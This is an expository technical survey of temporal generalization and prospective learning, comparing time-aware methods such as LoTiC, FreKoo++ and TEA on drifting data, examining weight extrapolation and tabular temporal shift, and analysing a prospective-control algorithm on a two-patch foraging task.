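Researchers usually try these methods first on data that rotate. In the two-moons problem, the learner has to tell apart two interleaved crescents of points that turn by 18° per period. Cai and colleagues trained on 15 periods and tested on the next five. With LLaMA-3, the error was 21.8% for ERM on all past data, 12.7% for a model trained only on the latest period, and 0.9% for LoTiC.

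LoTiC suits this problem well because it can represent a steady rotation exactly. If M is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, −θ) and (θ, 0), then exp(tM) is a rotation by the angle θt. The waves in FreKoo++ can also describe a steady rotation exactly. This resembles the tests in which the sine and cosine encoding already contained the right period, except that here the learner has to estimate the speed of rotation.

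In the irregularly timed version that Yu and colleagues use, the crescents make about one and three quarter turns during training, so every future orientation has already occurred. ERM had an error of 13.5% and FreKoo++ 1.3%. A model trained on the latest period alone had an error of 55.7%, because the crescents soon rotated away from their orientation in that period.

### Gains on real data

The table compares error rates on rotating and natural data. The rotating data are crescents and digits. The natural data are portraits from American school yearbooks, used to predict gender; electricity market records; figures on the popularity of online news; newspaper headlines, to be sorted by topic; and titles of scientific papers, to be sorted by subject.

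| Data | Time-aware method | ERM on all past data | Time-aware error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating crescents | FreKoo++ | 22.4% | 0.9% | 96% |
| Rotating crescents, LLaMA-3 | LoTiC | 21.8% | 0.9% | 96% |
| Rotating digits | FreKoo++ | 18.6% | 5.5% | 70% |
| Electricity market | FreKoo++ | 23.0% | 10.1% | 56% |
| Yearbook portraits | LoTiC | 12.5% | 6.1% | 51% |
| News popularity | FreKoo++ | 33.8% | 31.1% | 8% |
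| Paper titles, LLaMA-3 | LoTiC | 43.5% | 42.6% | 2% |
| Headlines, LLaMA-3 | LoTiC | 19.3% | 19.0% | 2% |

Time-aware methods can thus halve the error on natural data, but the gains on text are much smaller. The difference of 0.3 points on headlines is no larger than the variation between training runs. On paper titles, a LLaMA-3 model that Cai and colleagues fine-tuned on each year in turn had an error of 41.8%, lower than LoTiC's. LoTiC helped smaller language models more. It reduced the error of the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on paper titles from 53.2% to 48.4%.

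LoTiC also did better than ERM at continuing news articles. With LLaMA-3, it scored 14.3 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the true next sentence, against 12.2 for ERM. ROUGE-L depends more on shared wording than on shared meaning, so it's hard to say how much better the sentences were.

Some earlier methods did worse than ERM on news popularity, where gradient interpolation had an error of 36.4% and DRAIN 38.3%. On yearbook portraits, however, gradient interpolation had the highest average accuracy in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, 96.4% against 88.5% for ERM and 96.0% for TEA. They couldn't run it in full on their larger datasets, where fine-tuning would have taken 400 GPU hours for each pass through the data. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence of how gradient interpolation, the method closest to prospective ERM, would do on large natural datasets.

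ERM on all past data is also an easy method to beat when the data drift, so a fairer comparison is with a model that favours recent data. Liu and colleagues report the parts of TEA separately, averaged over seven datasets:

| Model | Average accuracy on future periods |
|---|---|
| ERM on all past data | 72.7% |
| Expert for the latest period | 74.1% |
| Equal average of all experts | 74.6% |
| TEA with forecast shares | 75.8% |

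Nearly half of the gain over ERM comes from using the latest expert, which involves no forecast. On paper titles it is more than three quarters. DiWA, an averaging method that ignores time, reaches 74.1% on the same seven datasets. (The published overall figure for DiWA is 74.8%, but the seven individual results don't average to that.)

Another experiment shuffled the order of the past periods, which leaves TEA with the same data but no usable trend. On yearbook portraits, TEA gained 7.5 points over ERM with the correct order and 7.0 with the shuffled order, so almost all of the improvement came from something other than anticipating change. On satellite photographs, the gain was 2.7 points with the correct order and 1.1 with the shuffled order, so more than half of it depended on having the periods in order.

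### Extrapolating from saved models

Madaan, Chopra and Cho report the least encouraging evidence in *Temporal Generalization: A Reality Check* (2025). They asked whether the saved weights of a model's past versions are enough to build a better model for the future.

Two of their tasks used news articles from 2012 to 2016, divided by month. One was to predict missing or following text, and the other was to summarise the articles. For both, they used T5 language models with 70 million and 770 million parameters, and tested each version on the next 12 months. The other four tasks used yearbook portraits, headlines, paper titles and satellite photographs, with smaller networks and horizons of three to ten years.

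For each new period they started from the previous weights and fine-tuned on the new data only. This gave a series of weights θ₁, …, θₜ, from which they built a model for the future in several ways. They kept the latest weights unchanged, averaged the past ones, shrank the latest ones by a factor α between 0 and 1, or continued the latest change:

θₜ + α·(θₜ − θₜ₋₁).

The value of α is the one that would have worked best one period earlier for predicting the current period, so choosing it required no future data. The table shows average accuracy on future periods for the four tasks that used smaller networks.

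| Task | ERM on all past data | Latest model | Average of past models | Extrapolated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 92.1% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 81.8% |
| Headlines | 69.4% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 66.3% |
| Paper titles | 42.8% | 47.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| Satellite photographs | 32.8% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 12.5% |

No method consistently beat the latest model. ERM was slightly ahead on satellite photographs, and a continual-learning method that discourages changes to important weights was slightly ahead on portraits (92.8%), but both leads were within the variation between runs. Standard methods for handling differences between groups of data, which ignore the order of the periods, were not consistently better either.

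Shrinking the weights made no real difference on these four tasks, where the best factor was 1. It helped a little on news. Over two future years of summarisation, the small T5 model had a perplexity of 7.56 with shrunken weights, 7.58 with the latest weights and 9.27 with extrapolated ones. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The appendix gives a single factor of 0.957 for all months, which seems inconsistent with a procedure that is supposed to choose a new factor each month.

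When Madaan and colleagues chose the step size α using future data, the best value kept changing and was sometimes negative, meaning that the weights should have moved backwards. The difficulty of choosing α was therefore not the only reason extrapolation failed.

One reason is that different weights can produce the same predictions. Suppose two hidden units have weights of 3 and 1 in one month, and 1.1 and 3.1 in the next. If the units have swapped roles, the network's predictions have hardly changed, but extrapolation would continue the apparent trend to −0.8 and 5.2. Starting each round of training from the previous round's weights makes such swaps less likely and improved all the methods, but it didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic test where the true coefficients followed a smooth curve, extrapolation worked for linear regression, whose weights are unique, and failed for a multilayer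 network.

These experiments don't test models that take time as an input. Madaan and colleagues excluded gradient interpolation because it requires changes to the network and full fine-tuning, and DRAIN and Koodos because they scale too poorly with model size. Their main setting also rules out retraining on old data, but a time-aware predictor needs that data to compare periods. The negative result is therefore about simple arithmetic on saved weights. A network could still learn how its predictions should change over time, even if its weights don't change in a clear pattern.

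On yearbook portraits, an equal average scored five points below the latest model in this study but matched the latest expert in the TEA experiments. The results probably differ because TEA's experts all stay close to one base model trained on every period, whereas successive fine-tuning over decades lets the early versions drift far from the late ones.

Madaan and colleagues conclude that better algorithms matter less than finding reasonable assumptions about how the data evolve. The positive results support this. LoTiC assumes that the data change according to one fixed linear law, which suits a rotation and may be roughly true of hairstyles and clothing over forty years. With the largest model, LoTiC gained almost nothing on headlines, which follow elections, wars and scandals. Liu and colleagues likewise say that TEA relies on smooth change and can't guarantee good performance after abrupt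 change.

### Language models that know the date

A language model can take time as an input without a new architecture, because the date can be part of the text. In 2022, Bhuwan Dhingra and colleagues trained T5 models on news articles with the year written in front of each. These models recalled facts from the training years better than models trained without the dates. They were also better calibrated on facts from later years, in that their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

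Good calibration about the future is useful, but it doesn't mean a model can predict what will happen. A model that is given the year can learn that the answer to "Who is the prime minister?" was different in 2012 and 2017. But it has no training examples for 2030, and the year alone gives it no information about who will win the elections in between.

Kai Nylund and colleagues obtained more promising results in 2024 by adding and subtracting the weights of language models fine-tuned on different periods. But Madaan and colleagues point out that this method used unlabelled text from the future period, and labelled future data to choose its settings. It adapts a model to a period that has already begun, which can be useful when text arrives before labels. The results don't show that past data alone were enough.

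### Time as an input for dated tables

Many tables of records have a date column, which makes them a natural place to try time-aware predictors, but *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) found that the usual benchmarks are badly suited to this. Of the 100 datasets it examined, 11 leaked information about the answers. Among those without such defects, 53 might drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to check. *TabReD* provides eight large datasets with dates, for problems such as predicting loan defaults, house prices, delivery times and weather.

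Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, used these datasets to test several ways of giving a network the timestamp as input. The training data always came before the test data. The figures are average changes in performance across three types of network, compared with leaving the timestamp out.

| Form of the time input | Average change |
|---|---|
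| Timestamp as a single number | −0.05% |
| Year, month, day, hour, minute and second | −0.39% |
| General-purpose learned encoding | +0.25% |
| Sines and cosines for the day, week, month and year, with a trend | +0.54% |

The best encoding relies on cycles that people already know about, yet its average gain is only about half a per cent. Most of that came from the plainest network, which improved by 1.31%. A network that looks up similar past records improved by 0.30%, and one with a more elaborate encoding of its other numerical inputs improved by 0.01%. These datasets have up to about a thousand columns, some of which may already contain the useful information from the date.

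Cai and Ye gained about four times as much by changing which past records the network trained on. Practitioners often set aside the latest records before the test period as a validation set, which they use to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. The network is then never trained on the records most like the test data. Choosing the validation records at random from the whole past improved performance by 2.17% on average, though results varied much more between runs. Training on the latest records and validating on the earliest ones improved it by 2.18%, with far less variation.

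The networks in this comparison didn't receive the timestamp, so they couldn't memorise which rule held on which date. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier advice to compare time encodings on data from the end of the record. For a time-aware network, a sensible compromise is to choose the encoding on the latest records and then retrain on all the records.

*In-context* models for tables receive labelled records together with a new one and predict the new record's label without further training. *TabDivER* (2026) found that looking up the most similar past records can mislead these models when the data drift, because records that look alike may have different labels in different years. Supplying a more varied selection raised the accuracy of TabPFN-v2 from 84.4% to 85.0% on six of the dated datasets. It made TabICL worse, because that model can already take in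 a much larger random sample.

In 2024, Kai Helli and colleagues trained a version of TabPFN, an in-context model, on artificial tables in which the causal relations between columns change over time, so that it could learn to infer the change from dated examples. Cai and Ye left this model out of their comparison because it depends on one particular architecture and takes a lot of compute to run. It is therefore unclear how it compares with a simple time encoding on the same eight datasets.

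### How the future leaks into a test

All these comparisons require test data that come later than the training data. Many published results for tabular data use random splits instead, in which training and test records cover the same dates. Rubachev and colleagues compared random and time-based splits of equal size and found that the random splits gave better scores and ranked the methods differently. XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree method, had a smaller lead over neural networks on the time-based splits. They suggest that on random splits it may have been using information about time left in the records.

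A model can do this without a date column. Suppose the papaya market switches between its two states at random, and each record includes a price that rises by one penny a day. The newcomer tastes five papayas a day and holds out a fifth of all records at random. For 99.8% of the held-out papayas, the training set contains at least one other papaya from the same day, with the same price. Because the price identifies the day, a flexible model can memorise each day's state and do well on the held-out papayas without being able to predict the distant future.

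Tuning on future data is a subtler problem, because the training set may contain no future data. Suppose a researcher tries 30 equally good settings and measures the accuracy of each on the future period with an independent random error of 0.5 percentage points. The highest-scoring one will look about one point better than it is. Results for similar settings tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the effect, but TEA's lead over its latest expert on paper titles is only 0.7 points. A gain of that size is weak evidence of an improvement unless the researchers fixed every setting before testing on future data.

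The choice of model can have the same effect. Cai and colleagues chose their training settings using only the observed periods, and they didn't use future errors to decide when to stop training. On yearbook portraits, they compared three forms of the matrix F(t), all trained on the years up to 1969 and tested on those from 1970 to 2013. The matrix exponential had an error of 9.3%, a small network that takes the time as its input had 11.5%, and a recurrent network had 12.9%. Someone choosing between them in 1969 wouldn't have known these errors, and with the recurrent form would have done worse than by fine-tuning an ordinary model on each period in turn, which gave 11.7%.

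## When the learner's actions affect what it meets next

In all the examples so far, the learner's predictions didn't affect the data. A wrong guess about a papaya doesn't change how it tastes. But a spam filter changes the spam, because senders rewrite the messages it blocks, and a robot's moves determine what it sees next. In such cases, a rule's low average loss on past data can be misleading even if the environment follows a simple, fixed law.

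### Predictions that move the state

De Silva and colleagues describe a small *Markov decision process*, a system whose next state depends only on its current state and the learner's action. The state is 0 or 1, and the learner predicts the next state. If it predicts k, the current state persists with probability θₖ, so the prediction is also an action.

Suppose θ₀ = 0.9 and θ₁ = 0.1, and the learner sees the current state before predicting. Then predicting 0 usually leaves the state unchanged, and predicting 1 usually flips it.

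| Rule | Error from state 0 | Error from state 1 | Time in state 0 | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the current state | 0.10 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.18 |
| Predict the other state | 0.10 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.82 |

In each state, the two rules are equally likely to be wrong at the next step, so a learner that looks only one step ahead can't choose between them. Their long-run errors differ because one rule keeps the process mostly in state 0, where prediction is easy, and the other keeps it mostly in state 1.

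ERM can pick a bad rule when the learner's predictions affect the outcomes. While the learner predicts the opposite of the current state, 90% of outcomes are 1s. On these data, "always predict 1" has an error of 0.10, the lowest of the four possible rules, so ERM picks it. But once the learner follows this rule, the state flips 90% of the time, both states become equally common, and the error rises to 0.50. The estimate of 0.10 was wrong because the past data contain only outcomes that followed the predictions the learner actually made.

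De Silva and colleagues simulated only the case θ₀ = θ₁ = 0.1, in which the prediction has no effect and the process is the two-state chain from before. They used a variant of *Q-learning*, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and its risk converged to the Bayes risk. This result doesn't show that the learner can perform well when its predictions affect later data.

### A track with two food patches

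*Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control* extends prospective ERM to actions. The hypothesis becomes a *policy*, which maps a position and a time to a move, and the loss is the negative of the reward. The test problem is foraging on a track of seven cells, with food patches A and B in the second and sixth cells. At each step, the agent can move one cell left or right, or stay put. It sees only the reward in its own cell, and its position is never reset to the start.

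In De Silva's description, patch A gives a reward that decays exponentially for 10 steps while patch B gives none. Then they swap, so a full cycle takes 20 steps. Moving between patches takes four steps, and the best policy is to leave at step 6 of each half-cycle and arrive just as the other patch's reward peaks. Leaving earlier loses reward without gaining anything, and leaving one step later gains one more decayed reward but misses the peak. The table assumes that the reward starts at 1 and falls by a fifth at each step. *Normalised regret* is the share of the best policy's reward that an agent fails to collect.

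| Policy | Reward per 20-step cycle | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leave at step 6 | 7.90 | 0 |
| Stay at one patch | 4.46 | 0.44 |
| Leave when the reward stops | 3.02 | 0.62 |

An agent that moves only after the reward stops always arrives four steps late and collects less reward than one that never moves. As with the alternating labels, reacting to fast, regular change can be worse than ignoring it.

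Prospective ERM can score any candidate rule on past papayas, because the newcomer learns how each one tasted regardless of what it predicted. A forager that spent the last 10 steps at A doesn't know what reward it would have received at B. The same problem arises in studies of medical treatments, where each patient has a possible outcome under every treatment but researchers see only one of those outcomes.

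### Two models and a short search

The algorithm fills in the missing rewards with a model's estimates. It works as follows:

1. **Warm-up.** Move at random for a while, recording each position, time and reward.
2. **Immediate model.** Train a model to predict the reward at any position and time, including positions the agent did not visit.
3. **Cumulative model.** Train another model to predict the total discounted reward that followed each recorded position and time.
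4. **Search.** List every sequence of the next six moves. With three possible moves at each step, there are 3⁶ = 729. Score each sequence by adding the immediate model's discounted predictions for the six steps to the cumulative model's prediction for everything after them.
5. **Choice.** Pick a sequence at random, with probability proportional to exp(η · score), and make its first move. Then add the new reward to the record, retrain both models and search again.

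Both models receive the sines and cosines that encode time. When the agent chooses a sequence, a larger η favours the best sequences more strongly. With η = 4, a sequence that scores 0.5 higher than another is about seven times as likely to be chosen. The paper describes η as decaying, but that would make the agent's choices more random over time. In the main experiments, the agent takes the highest-scoring sequence instead of choosing randomly. In a separate comparison, random choice reduced regret slightly faster at first, and both versions came close to the best policy.

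The search is practical only for short plans. Planning over a full 20-step cycle would mean scoring about 3.5 billion sequences, so larger problems would need a search that examines only promising sequences.

After the warm-up, the cumulative model has learned how much reward a randomly moving agent collects after each position, which can differ greatly from what a good planner would collect. Later data reduce this bias but still mix good decisions with bad ones.

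### What the convergence theorem assumes

The paper adapts Theorem 1 to control and concludes that this general kind of learner reaches the Bayes risk as data accumulate. It applies the same two conditions, consistency and uniform concentration, to policies and their rewards. Because some of these rewards are estimates, De Silva adds that the estimation errors must vanish, which requires the agent to keep gathering informative data. How fast the risk converges is an open problem.

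Uniform concentration is a much stronger assumption here than in Theorem 1. Let w(i) be the weight of a reward i steps ahead, and ỹ the observed or estimated reward. For every policy, the gap between

Σ w(s − t) · ỹₛ₊₁, summed over all s > t,

and the largest of the past sums

Σ w(s) · ỹₛ₊₁, with s running from 1 to m and uₜ ≤ m ≤ t,

must on average tend to zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 steps of the record carry 90% of the weight in the past sums, however long the record is. The condition therefore requires the future to be worth about as much from now on as it was from the very beginning.

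Foraging violates this condition. With a reward that falls by a fifth per step, the policy "stay at A" has a discounted value of 0.39 when A is about to peak and 0.14 when B is. The past sums converge to one number while the true value keeps changing, so the gap between them can't vanish for any class that contains this policy. The published proof assumes the two sums have the same limit, which is true for long-run averages but not for discounted rewards.

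Also, the theorem is about a learner that directly picks the policy with the best worst-case past sum, not about the algorithm. The evidence for the algorithm is therefore experimental.

### Foraging with and without a clock

An agent whose move depends only on its position can't go back and forth between the patches, because in the middle cells it would have to go right on some trips and left on others. Without randomising, its best option is to stay at one patch. De Silva observed this with *fitted Q-iteration* (FQI), which estimates the value of each action by repeated regression. After 50,000 steps of training without time as an input, the agent stayed at patch A for all of the next 100 steps. With time as an input, it moved between the patches almost exactly as the best policy does.

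In 2025, Bai and colleagues compared three agents on an earlier version of the task, in results they call preliminary. All three used an *actor-critic* design, in which one part of the network chooses moves and another estimates their value. The standard agent did not follow the best pattern of moves. The second agent, trained with a prospective objective but no time input, did better, though it left each patch a few steps too early. The third, which added the time encoding, came close to the best policy.

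The agent without a clock could commute because its input included its last 20 moves. Once on a perfect schedule, it could stay on it forever by repeating the move it made 20 steps earlier. The prospective objective's contribution is less clear. Bai and colleagues say that it gives recent events more weight, but in the printed formula the extra factors cancel and leave a plain average.

The 2026 experiments compared the new algorithm with FQI and two widely used methods that train neural networks to choose actions, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). De Silva reports these approximate learning times:

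| Method | Time as an input | Steps to near-zero regret |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective control | Yes | 100 |
| FQI, SAC and PPO | Yes | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| FQI, SAC and PPO | No | Never reached |

In another experiment in *Optimal control of the future via prospective learning with control*, the algorithm needed about 20 more steps after 200 random warm-up steps. A version that kept exploring at random needed about four times as much data. The default models were ensembles of decision trees. Neural networks also worked, but were four to ten times slower.

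De Silva found that the immediate model alone did nearly as well as both models together, while the cumulative model alone did poorly. The track's small size helps explain this. Six steps of look-ahead cover the four-move trip and the first rewards at the other patch, so the search can find the right time to leave without estimating the more distant future. If the patches were 10 cells apart, no six-move plan would reach the other patch, and the agent would depend on the cumulative model.

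### How fair is the comparison?

All the time-aware methods eventually learned the task, so having time as an input explains why some methods succeeded and others failed. The prospective algorithm's advantage is speed, which comes partly from a search that uses the exact effect of every move. The other methods had to learn those effects from experience. The PPO agent also updated its policy only every 512 steps, so it could not have learned anything in the first 100.

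The printed formulas for time-aware FQI contain a likely error. They compute the value of the next position at the current time step instead of the next one. An agent trained this way would act as if current rewards lasted forever, and would leave a patch only after its reward stopped. The tested agent left before that point, so the code probably uses the correct time.

A more informative baseline would use the same search and known moves, but replace the two models with a table of average rewards for each cell at each step of the cycle, which has only 7 × 20 = 140 entries. The prospective algorithm was also given the cycle length, since its time encoding includes a period of 20 steps. Without such a baseline, it's unclear how much of the speed comes from the two models and how much from planning with known moves.

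De Silva presents the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning, whose theory rests on the *Bellman equation*. In this equation, the value of a state is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. De Silva argues that the equation fails when the environment changes over time or the future depends on more than the current state. But if the state includes the step of the cycle, foraging becomes an ordinary, unchanging decision process with 140 states, and the equation holds. Konrad Kording, who helped start the research on prospective learning, concedes that, in general, a changing environment can be rewritten as a fixed one with a larger state, but argues that keeping the two separate makes it easier to think about how the world changes.

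### Reacting to change in reinforcement learning

Much recent work on changing environments aims to detect change and recover from it, often by restarting learning from time to time. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a full restart discards everything the agent has learned, and that restarts on a fixed schedule happen whether or not the current policy still works. Their partial, adaptive and selective restarts reduced *dynamic regret*, the reward lost relative to the best policy at each moment, by up to 91% compared with an earlier restart method. The learner in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) erases its history whenever a test indicates that the environment has changed.

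On the foraging track, an agent that forgot everything at each swap would lose knowledge it needs again 10 steps later. Theory of this kind is also of little use for such a task. According to *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026), most of it covers problems with finitely many states and actions and a limited total amount of change. Each swap adds to that total, so over a long run even a regular cycle counts as a lot of change.

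Other methods try to use patterns in the change. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models how tasks develop when they change at irregular intervals within an episode. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) considers gradual drift controlled by a hidden quantity. That quantity may return to earlier values, so the agent benefits from remembering old conditions. Both settings are closer to prospective learning than restarts are. Neither assumes a known calendar, so both would be useful tests for an agent whose time encoding lists only fixed periods.

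Learning without resets is hard even when the environment doesn't change. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) shows that SAC can fail on simulated robots when researchers stop returning them to a starting pose at regular intervals, even if they still reset robots that fall over. The foraging agents were never reset either, but a wrong move there does little harm, since every cell is at most six moves from any other. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey, describes research on continual reinforcement learning as "relatively nascent" and says that one algorithm is unlikely to suit all environments.

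### When the environment responds

The foraging experiments leave out most of what makes acting harder than predicting, because the agent's moves change only its own position and it knows exactly how. De Silva suggests that an agent in a less familiar environment could learn a model of its moves' effects, but notes that errors would build up over a plan. If each predicted step were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six steps of a six-step plan would be right about 74% of the time.

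The food also follows its schedule whether or not the agent eats any. In many real environments, animals deplete a patch by feeding there, and it recovers when they leave. Two visits at the same point in the calendar could then yield different amounts of food, depending on what the agent did before. A reward model that receives only position and time would average over these cases, so it would also need the agent's recent history. Spam filtering is harder because senders respond to the filter, and a new policy may provoke behaviour that is absent from the recorded data.
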